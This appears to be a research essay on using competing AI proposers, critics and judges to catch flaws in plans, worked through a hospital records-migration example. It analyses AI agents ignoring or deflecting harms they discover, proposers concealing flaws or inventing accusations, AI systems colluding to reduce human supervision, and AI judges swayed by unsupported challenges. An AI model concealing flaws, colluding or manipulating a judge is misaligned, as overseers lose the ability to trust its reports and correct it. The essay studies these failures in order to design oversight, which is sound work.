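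The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. An AI system that read the agents' transcripts found that teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover the harm. When an agent did discover it, the team was less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said fixing it was another agent's job, argued it didn't need fixing, or ignored it.

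In a statistical analysis covering five models, these differences in testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This doesn't prove that they caused the gap, since the experiment didn't control how much the agents tested. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, they accounted for only 16% of the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant.

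Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the agents were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy on the sepsis task was to give one agent responsibility for the whole program's safety and the authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The study tested only Claude models, and its agents were cooperating. Unlike those coding agents, a rival has a prize to gain by speaking up, but with many rivals that prize may be too small to matter. A judge could similarly make one named proposer responsible for inspecting each plan, so that no proposer can assume another will do it.

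### When a report helps the rival

A proposer that learns of a flaw in its plan may be able to repair it before the judge decides. Such repairs benefit the hospital, but a rival that reports a flaw can end up improving its competitor's plan.

Let *f* be the chance that B's proposer repairs the flaw in time. If the repair only restores plan B to an equal chance with plan A, A's chance of adoption after reporting is (1 − *f*) + *f*/2. This is never below the 1/2 it has if its proposer stays silent, but the gain from reporting shrinks from 1/2 to (1 − *f*)/2. If a repair is 90% likely, A's proposer gains only 5% of the prize, and a modest downside to disclosure would be enough to keep it quiet.

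The repair might also put plan B ahead. Each plan in the example has at most one flaw, so management would know that the repaired plan B was sound and value it at +10, compared with +4 for the unexamined plan A. A's proposer would then win only if the repair failed, which has probability 1 − *f*, so it would do better to keep quiet whenever the repair was more likely than not to succeed. A rival would therefore be least willing to report the flaws that are easiest to fix.

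A's proposer could also hold back its report until the last minute. Management would then have to choose plan A, worth +4, when an earlier report might have given it a repaired plan B worth +10. Forbidding changes after submission would remove the reason to delay, but management would also have to reject good plans over small mistakes. The hospital could instead allow repairs and give the proposer that found the flaw a share of the prize. If a repair were certain to succeed and put plan B ahead, A's proposer would need more than half the prize to prefer reporting to silence. The share could be smaller if the hospital also penalised concealment.

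### Could the proposers collude?

In the cases so far, each proposer has kept quiet because silence earned it a higher reward in that contest. A broader worry is that advanced AI systems would cooperate against their overseers as a general policy, whatever rewards the designer offered.

Drexler thinks designers can prevent this. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easier when the colluders are few, have similar histories and aims, and can succeed without everyone's participation. It is also easier when they can communicate freely, make repeated decisions, see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition by using many different systems, limiting their communication, and giving each one a single decision with no memory of earlier ones. They can also arrange the work so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception.

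Some of this advice fits the hospital calculations well. A system with no memory cannot keep track of a truce over eleven contests, and a system that must submit its report before seeing its rival's cannot retaliate. The advice to use many systems is less clearly right when they are all proposers. Ten proposers would struggle to keep a secret if any of them could gain by revealing it, but a proposer that exposed one of ten equally placed plans would gain only 1/90 of the prize. Drexler's case is stronger for auditors and other critics whose reward doesn't depend on a plan of their own. Using varied systems also doesn't help with a flaw that all their plans share.

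Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, rejects the approach for systems much more intelligent than people. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he expects them to find a way to cooperate. Each could work out how the others were likely to reason, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join the arrangement, because they would not understand the systems well enough to predict them. Yudkowsky concedes that a system might betray another whose goals were the exact opposite of its own, but he thinks current training methods give developers nothing like the control over goals needed to create such a pair.

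His objection matters even under a zero-sum reward, because a system may care about more than the reward. Suppose both hospital plans are flawed, as before, but each flaw would also leave AI systems with less human supervision. Both proposers value that at 0.5, whichever plan management adopts. The table adds this value to the zero-sum reward and lists the result for A's proposer first, then B's.

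| | B's proposer keeps quiet | B's proposer reports |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposer keeps quiet | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| A's proposer reports | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The proposers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by reporting flaws in the other's plan, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual exposure. Standard game theory predicts that both will report if they meet only once and decide separately. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to escape the dilemma by predicting each other's choices. Drexler's conditions are meant to prevent this by making the systems different from one another and limiting what each knows about the others.

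Drexler also replies that he is arguing only that some combinations of systems would not collude, so examples of combinations that would collude do not refute him. That is logically sound, but a designer still has to know which combinations are safe. Copies of one model are an obvious problem, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Drexler accepts that copies may support each other's deceptions and says that for some purposes a designer should count them as a single source of information. A contest between two copies would then offer much less protection than one between two independently developed systems.

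The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple partly agrees with both Drexler and Yudkowsky. He finds Drexler convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this would take careful design and many systems. He agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, collusion becomes almost certain as the systems become more capable. He prefers to use AI where it can affect how quickly a program finds an answer but not whether the answer is correct, which leaves the systems little opportunity to coordinate.

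Two proposers that write free-form plans and read each other's criticisms are close to the case that worries davidad. The hospital could make collusion harder by using models from different developers and collecting their reports separately. It could also record which systems concealed flaws and have their developers penalise concealment in training, without giving the systems any memory of past contests. The penalties would discourage silence, and the lack of memory would make a long-running truce difficult. Neither measure would prevent cooperation that relies on each system predicting what the other will do.

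## Why would no rival reveal a flaw that all the plans share?

Both hospital plans start by copying patient records from the old system into the new one, and both assume that the old system can export them intact. Suppose its export function leaves out every scanned document, including consent forms and letters from other hospitals. Each plan is then worth −10, and management should keep the old system.

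If neither proposer mentions the flaw, management adopts one of the plans at random, so each proposer has a 1/2 chance of winning the prize. If A's proposer reports it, the technicians can confirm it by exporting a few hundred records, and management rejects both plans. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces A's proposer's chance of winning from 1/2 to 0, and B's proposer faces the same choice.

When each plan has a different flaw, a proposer can expose its rival's flaw and hope that its own stays hidden. When the plans share a flaw, reporting it rules out both, so the proposers will keep quiet without any threat or agreement. Similarly, if every brand of printer uses expensive ink, a maker that warns shoppers about ink prices may just put them off buying a printer at all.

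Shared flaws also make a rival's silence less reassuring. In the earlier calculation, the rival reported 80% of flaws, so its silence lowered the chance of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.08. Suppose instead that 20 plans in every 100 have a flaw of their own and another 10 share a flaw with the rival's plan. If the rival reports 16 of the 20 and none of the 10, it stays silent about 84 plans, of which 14 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw after silence is 0.17. If the hospital loses 50 from a flawed plan, a plan that passes this inspection is worth 0 on average, but a management that overlooks shared flaws would value it at +5.3. Trials with planted flaws would not correct this mistake unless management planted the same flaw in both plans.

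### Rewards that would break the silence

The table shows the average reward of A's proposer under several arrangements, assuming that B's proposer stays silent.

| Arrangement | A's proposer stays silent | A's proposer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prize for adoption | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each proposer also gets 1/2 if management rejects both | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A proposer also gets 0.6 for reporting the flaw | 1/2 | 0.6 |
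| Simple prize, but A's proposer can switch to an unaffected plan | 1/2 | 1 |
| Simple prize, but management must adopt one of the plans | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If each proposer receives a reward of 1/2 when management rejects both plans, reporting a shared flaw no longer lowers a proposer's reward, but neither proposer has a reason to report it. Even a small disadvantage to reporting would keep them quiet. The zero-sum reward has the same weakness because it is the same scheme on a different scale (add 1 to each zero-sum reward and halve the result).

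Announcing a provisional winner also helps under either version of this reward, as it does when there are many proposers. If management intends to adopt plan B, A's proposer expects nothing if it stays silent but would get 1/2 if management rejected both plans, so it now gains by reporting the shared flaw. One drawback of the reward is that two poor plans earn the proposers as much in total as two good ones, so both proposers might not bother to write good plans.

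Paying whoever reports the flaw gives a proposer a reason to speak at any stage, provided management pays only for flaws its technicians confirm. If the reporter gets nothing else when management rejects both plans, the payment has to be more than 1/2, because the reporter gives up a 1/2 chance of winning the prize. A payment of 0.2 might not work, because each proposer would report if it expected the other to, but would stay silent if it expected the other to stay silent. If management already pays each proposer 1/2 on rejection, any extra payment that covers the cost of reporting is enough.

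A proposer that can avoid the flaw needs no special reward for reporting it. A's proposer might, for example, keep the old system running so that doctors can still open the scanned documents. This costs more, so management values the revised plan at only +2, compared with +4 for an unexamined plan that relies on the export. If A's proposer switched without explaining why, it would lose to plan B. If it switches and reports the flaw, management values plan B at −10 and the revised plan A wins. The advantage disappears if B's proposer can copy the solution in time, so management might let only the proposer that reported the flaw revise its plan.

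Having many proposers can help here, although it weakens the incentive to expose a single rival. If nine of ten equally placed plans rely on the export, the proposer of the tenth can raise that plan's chance of adoption from 1/10 to 1 with a single report.

If management had to adopt one of the plans, A's proposer would lose nothing by reporting the flaw, because two equally bad plans would still have equal chances. A proposer would even gain if the flaw did more damage to its rival's plan. Suppose plan A's weekend switch would lose the scanned documents for every ward at once, causing damage of 20, while under plan B the staff would notice the problem in the first ward and limit the damage to 5. B's proposer would then report the flaw and win, and the hospital would lose 5. If management can reject both plans, B's proposer stays quiet under the simple prize, and the hospital loses 12.5 on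 average by picking at random. The option to reject both therefore leaves the hospital worse off here. It would do better than in either case by keeping the option and paying for the report, since it would then lose only the payment.

### When no proposer sees the flaw

All these repairs assume that at least one proposer knows about the export problem. If none of them reveals it, they may all have missed it because they share training data, methods or assumptions. A larger reward may make them search harder, but it can't give them knowledge they all lack.

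Management could try to find out which explanation applies by giving both plans to fresh copies of the same models. These copies would have no plans of their own and would be paid for each confirmed flaw. If they find the export problem, the proposers probably could have found it too, and better incentives should help. If they also miss it, management needs a different kind of critic.

Adding critics is much less useful when they overlook the same things. If each critic independently misses 30% of flaws, three critics will all miss only 2.7%. But suppose 10% of flaws are invisible to every critic, and each critic independently misses two ninths of the rest, which still makes 30% overall. Three critics will then all miss about 11%, and no number of extra critics can bring the figure below 10%.

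Chen (2026) uses a model of this kind in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* to prove that the rates at which pairs of systems fail together don't determine how often three or more all fail. Most research reports only the rates for pairs.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison of pairs of models, based on multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

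Even models that erred independently would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. However, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is worrying for a contest between proposers, because its designer would want to use the most capable models available.

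Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look too similar. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy and divides the result by the largest excess possible. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

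Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

The judge may have the same blind spot as the proposers. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Still, if an AI judge also assumes that old records can be exported, it won't question that assumption in either hospital plan.

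Chen measured how often every model in a large pool fails, which is closer to what the hospital needs to know. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate Chen estimated from the correlations between pairs of models. On hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63, or 7.9%. When 52 models answered multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed the same 10, or 12.7%. The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect of removing the options matters because a critic reading a plan doesn't get a list of possible flaws to choose from.

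### Evidence from tasks closer to planning

Most of these tests have short answers and a fixed answer key, whereas a plan combines many choices and rests on assumptions that may be unwritten. In what is probably the closest experiment to the export problem, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) asked AI coding agents to write a program from a specification for a missile-launch decision. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, then ran the 48 programs that passed the initial tests on the same million inputs.

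Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Hospital management's request for proposals might likewise say that the old records can be exported, and every proposer might believe it.

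The problem also affects people. In a 1986 experiment, 27 people independently wrote the same program, and their failures were strongly correlated. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, whose failures were also strongly correlated. Taking a majority vote among three of the agents' programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Planning, like forecasting, requires judgments about what will happen. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well behind the best models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range among human forecasters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research and any two forecasters will make similar errors when an event surprises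 everyone. But a hidden problem with the export might be such a surprise, and the correlation would then be a fair warning that rival models could all miss it.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to judging plans than answering quiz questions is. They measured how far the models' ratings differed from human ones. Between two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65.

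AI systems may also propose similar plans. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) looked at seven common business choices, such as whether to use AI to assist workers or replace them. The models mostly favoured the fashionable option whatever the company's circumstances, and Levina describes their choices across thousands of simulations as almost uniform. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that 12 models also tended to produce similar research hypotheses, and that the length of their answers did not explain the similarity.

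The best-known evidence on open-ended answers is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to measure how similar different models' responses were. For the 25 models in their main results, average similarity ranged from 71% to 82%. But two answers to the same request will usually be somewhat similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 80%, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

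Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that level two or three times as often, so some convergence seems to remain. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made responses more varied, which suggests that a hospital could get more varied plans by asking for them. Similar plans are not necessarily bad, though. Both proposers might export the old records because that is usually sensible.

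### What different critics would add

Using different models seems to reduce shared errors only partly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates by 15 models, found a correlation of about 0.65 between models' errors, and pairs from the same family were not clearly more alike than other pairs. The fact that a critic comes from a different developer is therefore weak evidence that it will notice different things.

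Experiments on checking give similar results. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the model it checked, and helped less as the two models' answers became more alike.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had apparently written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by that model and a different one found 56.7%. However, this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its being different. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more hopeful, as models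 from three companies missed different planted defects and together caught them all.

Management should also avoid deciding by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The technicians can check the export problem themselves, so they can confirm it even if only one critic reports it and all the others disagree. Management should collect the reports before the critics talk to each other, because discussion can remove useful disagreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three AI agents were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after a debate than after thinking separately.

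An outside critic loses nothing when management rejects both plans, so it has no reason to hide a shared flaw. But if it runs on a model similar to the proposers', it may never notice the flaw. Litvak's AI reviewers, for example, all missed the same seven omissions. A human critic may catch flaws that an AI misses. *PRISM* (2026) describes a case in which an AI reviewer and a group of human reviewers each found about nine valid flaws that the other had missed, and only two flaws appeared on both lists. That comparison covered a single paper, but a records clerk at the hospital might similarly know about the missing scans from experience.

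Management could also require someone to argue for rejecting every plan. Asking the proposers to do this wouldn't work under the simple prize, since each would benefit from making the argument weak. Management could instead use an outside critic and pay it for confirmed flaws rather than for rejections, so that it would gain nothing by attacking sound plans.

The requirement helps mainly because comparing two plans draws attention to their differences, and the plans don't differ on the export. To argue against both at once, the critic would have to list what they both depend on, including anything taken from management's request. The technicians could then test the most important items. A trial export would reveal the missing scans even if every AI system had assumed the export would work.

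## What can a judge learn from an accusation it cannot check?

The technicians can settle the question of the missing scans with a trial export. They have no similar way to test the prediction that tired nurses will go back to paper by Monday morning after a weekend switch under plan A. If B's proposer makes this accusation, management has to decide how much to believe it before anyone can see whether it is true.

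If management knows how the accuser behaves, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of a flaw after an accusation. Let *t* be the probability that B's proposer accuses plan A if the plan is flawed, and *f* the probability that it does so if the plan is sound. After an accusation, the chance of a flaw is 0.3*t*/(0.3*t* + 0.7*f*). If the proposer accuses whether or not there is a flaw, *t* equals *f* and the chance stays at 0.3. If it accuses every flawed plan and half of the sound ones, the chance rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46.

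How much an accusation should raise a judge's belief that a plan is flawed depends only on the ratio of *t*, the share of flawed plans the proposer accuses, to *f*, the share of sound plans it accuses. If a proposer accuses 20% of flawed plans and 2% of sound ones, its accusations deserve as much belief as those of a proposer that accuses every flawed plan and 10% of sound ones.

| Ratio of *t* to *f* | Chance of a flaw after an accusation | Value of the accused plan |
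|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +4 |
| 1.1 | 0.32 | +3.6 |
| 2 | 0.46 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.56 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 0.81 | −6.2 |

If plan A were the only plan, management would still adopt it after an accusation with a ratio of 2, because its value of +0.8 is better than keeping the old system. Management would reject it only if the ratio were above 7/3. But an unexamined plan B is worth +4, so plan A loses to it at any ratio above 1, even 1.1. Weak accusations therefore matter most when a judge is comparing plans that otherwise look equally good. If management had given plan A only a 10% chance of a flaw before the accusation, a ratio of 2 would lower its value from +8 to +6.4, and plan A would still win.

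### Why both rivals end up accusing

Suppose management treats every accusation as having a ratio of 2. The table shows the chance that it adopts plan A.

| | B's proposer keeps quiet | B's proposer accuses plan A |
|---|---|---|
| A's proposer keeps quiet | 1/2 | 0 |
| A's proposer accuses plan B | 1 | 1/2 |

A's proposer gains 1/2 by accusing, whatever B's proposer does and whether or not plan B has a flaw. The same is true for B's proposer, so both always accuse. *f* rises to 1, and a management that understands this goes back to 0.3 for each plan. The hospital's average result is +4, the same as it would be without any accusations.

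If A's proposer always accuses, while B's proposer accuses only when plan A really has a flaw, plan A wins 85% of the contests. Training that reinforces winning would then push B's proposer towards inventing accusations too.

Management can also end up worse off than if it had heard no accusations. If it believes that a flawed plan is three times as likely to be accused as a sound one, it values both accused plans at −1.25 and keeps the old system, although each plan is worth +4 on average.

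When nobody can tell a real flaw from an invented one, a zero-sum reward encourages proposers to invent flaws as strongly as to expose real ones. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2023) states the general result that claims convey no information when making them carries no penalty and the parties' interests conflict.

A judge can still learn from claims it cannot check when interests overlap. Sanesi and Vaccari describe an outcome in which each of two sources recommends the option it prefers. When both recommend the same option, a judge whose preferences lie between theirs can safely follow them. Two proposers that cared somewhat about patients might agree in this way that a plan was too dangerous, but proposers that cared only about winning never would. In Sanesi and Vaccari's setting, making the second source more biased never helps the judge.

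*Political Scandal* (Dziuda and Howell, 2021) models two parties that know something about a politician's conduct. The opposing party can accuse the politician, truthfully or not, and the politician's own party can admit or deny what it knows. Each party weighs its reputation for honesty against its interest in whether the politician survives politically. As the parties become more polarised and their interests move further apart, scandals become more likely but voters learn less from them.

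According to a summary of the work by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, polarisation makes the opposing party readier to accuse falsely and the politician's own party readier to hide real misconduct. Voters then have little choice but to ignore scandals. A politician whom voters already disliked may even gain support if his or her party denies the accusations vehemently enough. In *Political Scandal*, places with many scandals do not necessarily have more misbehaviour. Likewise, the hospital shouldn't assume that a plan with twelve accusations against it is worse than a plan with three.

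### When false accusations are expensive

An accusation can carry information if the accuser faces a larger penalty for a false one than for a true one. Suppose a true accusation carries no penalty, while the penalty for a false one varies between contests and is equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole prize. Accusing still raises a proposer's chance of adoption by 1/2, so a proposer that has found no flaw accuses in the half of contests where the penalty is less than half the prize. Flawed plans are always accused and sound plans are accused half the time, which gives the ratio of 2. An accused plan is worth +0.8 on average, and a plan that is not accused is sound and worth +10. The hospital's average result rises from +4 to +6.1.

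Sanesi and Vaccari's main model covers this middle ground between claims that carry no penalty for lying and claims backed by hard proof. Sources report how good an option is, and the further a report strays from the truth, the larger the penalty for the source. A source that the judge ignores gains nothing by lying. It could say anything if there were no penalty, but because there is one, it tells the truth, which gives the judge a reason to listen.

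Whether the judge needs a second source depends on how sceptical it is. In one of Sanesi and Vaccari's numerical settings, a source that favours an option gains the option's value to the judge plus 1 if the judge adopts it, and loses *x*² if it exaggerates that value by *x*. In the least informative outcome, the judge adopts the option on any claim of about 0.39 or more, so the source can get options as bad as −0.39 adopted without a net loss. A more sceptical judge could insist on a claim of at least 1. A source with an option worth −0.1 would then gain 0.9 from adoption but lose 1.21 by exaggerating by the required 1.1, so it wouldn't try. This judge never adopts a bad option, but a source with a fairly good option also has to exaggerate to get it adopted.

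A single source can therefore serve a very sceptical judge almost perfectly, and better than two competing sources would. In the least informative outcome, a second source helps the judge if it has an equal and opposite bias and faces the same penalty for lying as the first. The judge then adopts fewer bad options, but sometimes refuses good ones because the second source exaggerates. Both kinds of mistake disappear as the second source's penalty for lying grows. Sanesi and Vaccari conclude that having several sources and holding them accountable work best together, and that stronger opposition has no value in itself.

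They also find that better decisions can lower total welfare, but the total includes what the sources gain from getting their way. A hospital has little reason to count an AI proposer's reward as a benefit.

In Vaccari's version with two sources, each mixes truth and exaggeration unpredictably, and the judge decides which of them bears the burden of proof when they disagree. If the two sources are alike, the judge believes whichever makes the more extreme claim. This makes sense when extreme claims are harder to fake, but if accusations take no effort to fake, the same rule favours whichever proposer makes the more alarming one.

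A proposer might avoid lying to protect its reputation, but a lie damages its reputation only if somebody discovers it. A false accusation that succeeds prevents the event that would have exposed it. If management believes the warning about the nurses and rejects plan A, nobody will ever see whether the nurses would have gone back to paper.

Management could sometimes adopt the accused plan anyway. Suppose it does so one time in ten when only one plan is accused. A lone false accuser then raises its chance of adoption from 1/2 to 0.9 and faces exposure one time in ten, so the damage to its reputation must exceed the value of four prizes to deter it. An accuser that words its claim vaguely enough may never face exposure. And if the proposers don't remember earlier contests, a bad record matters to them only if their developers penalise it in training.

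### When several critics make the same accusation

A judge without proof can look for a second accuser. In *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, Lee and Suen (2020) ask why anyone should believe an allegation of sexual misconduct without hard evidence. In their model, a guilty person may harm a victim in each of two periods, while an innocent person may meet a false accuser in each. Victims and false accusers face the same burdens in reporting and gain the same from an arrest. They differ only in that a victim has more reason to expect that another victim could support the report, because offenders tend to repeat their crimes.

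If the authorities act only after two reports, speaking first is worthwhile mainly for someone who expects another person to follow. Victims have more reason to expect this, so they speak first more often than false accusers. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 60% chance of another victim, while a false accuser thinks there is a 20% chance of another false accuser. If neither minds waiting, Lee and Suen's formula implies that 45% of victims report at once, compared with 17% of false accusers.

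With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, and victims and false accusers equally common, the authorities should revise it as follows:

| Reports | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| One prompt report | 0.47 |
| A prompt report, then a delayed one from an earlier period | 0.69 |
| Two prompt reports | 0.77 |

Delayed reports are weaker evidence because false accusers are more likely than truthful ones to wait until somebody else has spoken. They are still evidence, and many true reports are late.

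The same reasoning applies to plans if any critic can find a real flaw, while two critics are unlikely to invent the same false one. Management should then take the prediction about the nurses more seriously if two critics make it separately. With only two proposers, each plan has a single rival, so the second critic has to come from outside the contest. The argument is weaker if the critics run on similar models, because several of them might make the same plausible remark about tired staff when asked to attack a weekend switch, even if none had found a reason to believe it.

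Lee and Suen contrast their result with one by Pei and Strulovici, who assume that offenders plan ahead. In their model, an offender who expects punishment only after several reports will limit the number of victims, so a real victim expects less support than a false accuser does. As the punishment grows, allegations become almost uninformative. A proposer could cause the same problem by hiding a flaw where only one kind of critic would notice it.

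The way a judge collects accusations also affects how credible they are. Lee and Suen examine Callisto, a reporting system used by several universities that passes on an allegation only when a second person names the same offender. They find that two reports from such a system are less credible than two made in the ordinary way, probably because a lone accuser risks nothing and so can more easily report falsely on the off chance of a match. Sealed reports protect the hospital's proposers from retaliation, but management should eventually open all of them, including those that nobody else supports.

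A judge that relies on how many critics agree may dismiss a correct accusation. Sanesi and Vaccari show that with three or more fully informed sources, telling the truth can be best for every source if the judge believes whatever all but one of them report. In their model, a source that disagrees with all the others must be wrong, but in the hospital, the lone dissenter may be the only critic that noticed the flaw.

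### Early and late accusations

An early accusation gives the judge time to investigate, even if the judge can't check it immediately. For instance, management could try the weekend switch in one ward and see what the nurses do.

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models an accuser who wants an audience to believe the worst of the accused on a fixed date, such as election day. The accuser finds damaging material at a random time and knows whether scrutiny is likely to confirm it. Releasing it early allows more scrutiny, which helps a true claim and hurts a false one. Accusers with false claims therefore tend to wait, and audiences rightly find early claims more credible. In equilibrium, the extra credibility of an early release just offsets the extra risk of exposure, so an accuser with a false claim gains nothing by releasing it earlier.

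We can apply their formulas to the hospital, where the prior chance of a flaw is 30%. Suppose a proposer has a 63% chance of finding material, true or false, during the review, and a false accusation made on the first day has an 86% chance of being exposed by the deadline. The table shows how likely management should think a flaw is when it first hears the accusation.

| Time of the accusation | Chance of a flaw |
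|---|---|
| First fifth of the review | 1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.76 |
| Halfway | 0.32 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.24 |
| At the deadline | 0.21 |

After an accusation at the deadline, management thinks the rival's plan is exactly as likely to be flawed as it would if the proposer had stayed silent. That probability is below 0.3 in both cases, because a proposer with a true accusation would probably have made it earlier. An accusation made in the middle of the review has little credibility at first but gains some each day that nobody refutes it.

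The evidence from politics fits the theory but is thin. Gratton and colleagues classified 15 scandals from the first terms of five US presidents between 1977 and 2008 as real or fake, based on what later came to light. The fake ones clustered just before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term. This difference in timing was not statistically significant over the whole term (p = 0.114), but it was in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), which contained only ten scandals.

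Management should also apply the theory with care, because a late accusation may be true. A's proposer may hold back a true report until its rival has no time to repair the flaw, and some flaws take a long time to find. If a late accusation describes something serious, management should probably extend the deadline rather than believe or ignore it.

### Do judges discount interested critics enough?

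All these calculations assume that the judge draws the right inference, but there is now a good deal of evidence that AI judges often give in to baseless criticism.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed its task. The researchers added a remark to each judge's instructions that contradicted its original verdict. In one version, the speaker admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" and thought that the agent might not have finished. This remark turned an average of 11% of correct verdicts into wrong ones across four judges and five datasets. A confident assessment attributed to a senior expert had a stronger effect. Neither speaker said which part of the task was unfinished.

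An ideal judge would give some weight to a neutral person's remark, so some of these reversals were reasonable. But a remark based on a quick skim is weak evidence compared with the judge's own inspection of the work. Neither speaker had a competing plan to promote, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI judges would discount a critic they knew was a rival.

Judges also back down after announcing a decision. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), challenges that appealed to authority reversed 74% of AI judges' verdicts. The judges' stated confidence was between 70 and 100 in every case, so it couldn't help identify which verdicts were likely to change. When judges changed their minds, they mostly wrote new justifications instead of correcting the old ones. A hospital manager reading the final explanation might therefore see a reasoned case against plan A, with no sign that the judge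 had deferred to a confident critic.

Some reversals correct mistakes, so a high reversal rate isn't necessarily bad. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests separately how a judge responds to mild doubt, a counter-argument, an expert's authority and a claimed consensus, and it distinguishes reversals that fix an error from those that introduce one. The hospital could run the same test on its AI judge before using it.

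AI judges can also make the opposite mistake and drop a sound objection because the other side has a plausible reply. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with the answer. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" before seeing an explanation. They accepted only 10% when the explanation gave no support for the answer.

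The effect varied a lot between models. It averaged about 20 points for open-source judges, but two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers after reading an explanation. The choice of judge may therefore matter as much as any rule about who may speak. In the hospital, A's proposer could answer a true warning about the nurses with a sensible-sounding paragraph about training and overtime, and many AI judges would then approve the plan.

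This problem would be hard to fix by telling judges to ignore criticism, because accurate criticism can help them. Ebadian and colleagues' AI judges did better after receiving hints about flaws, and all of those hints were true. A judge that responds well to true hints is likely to respond to false ones too, unless it can tell them apart.

How management presents an accusation may also matter. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests whether a model concedes more readily when a counter-argument comes as a reply in conversation than when the model compares both answers side by side. If models do concede more readily in conversation, management should collect the accusation and the accused proposer's answer, then show the AI judge both at once before it gives any verdict.

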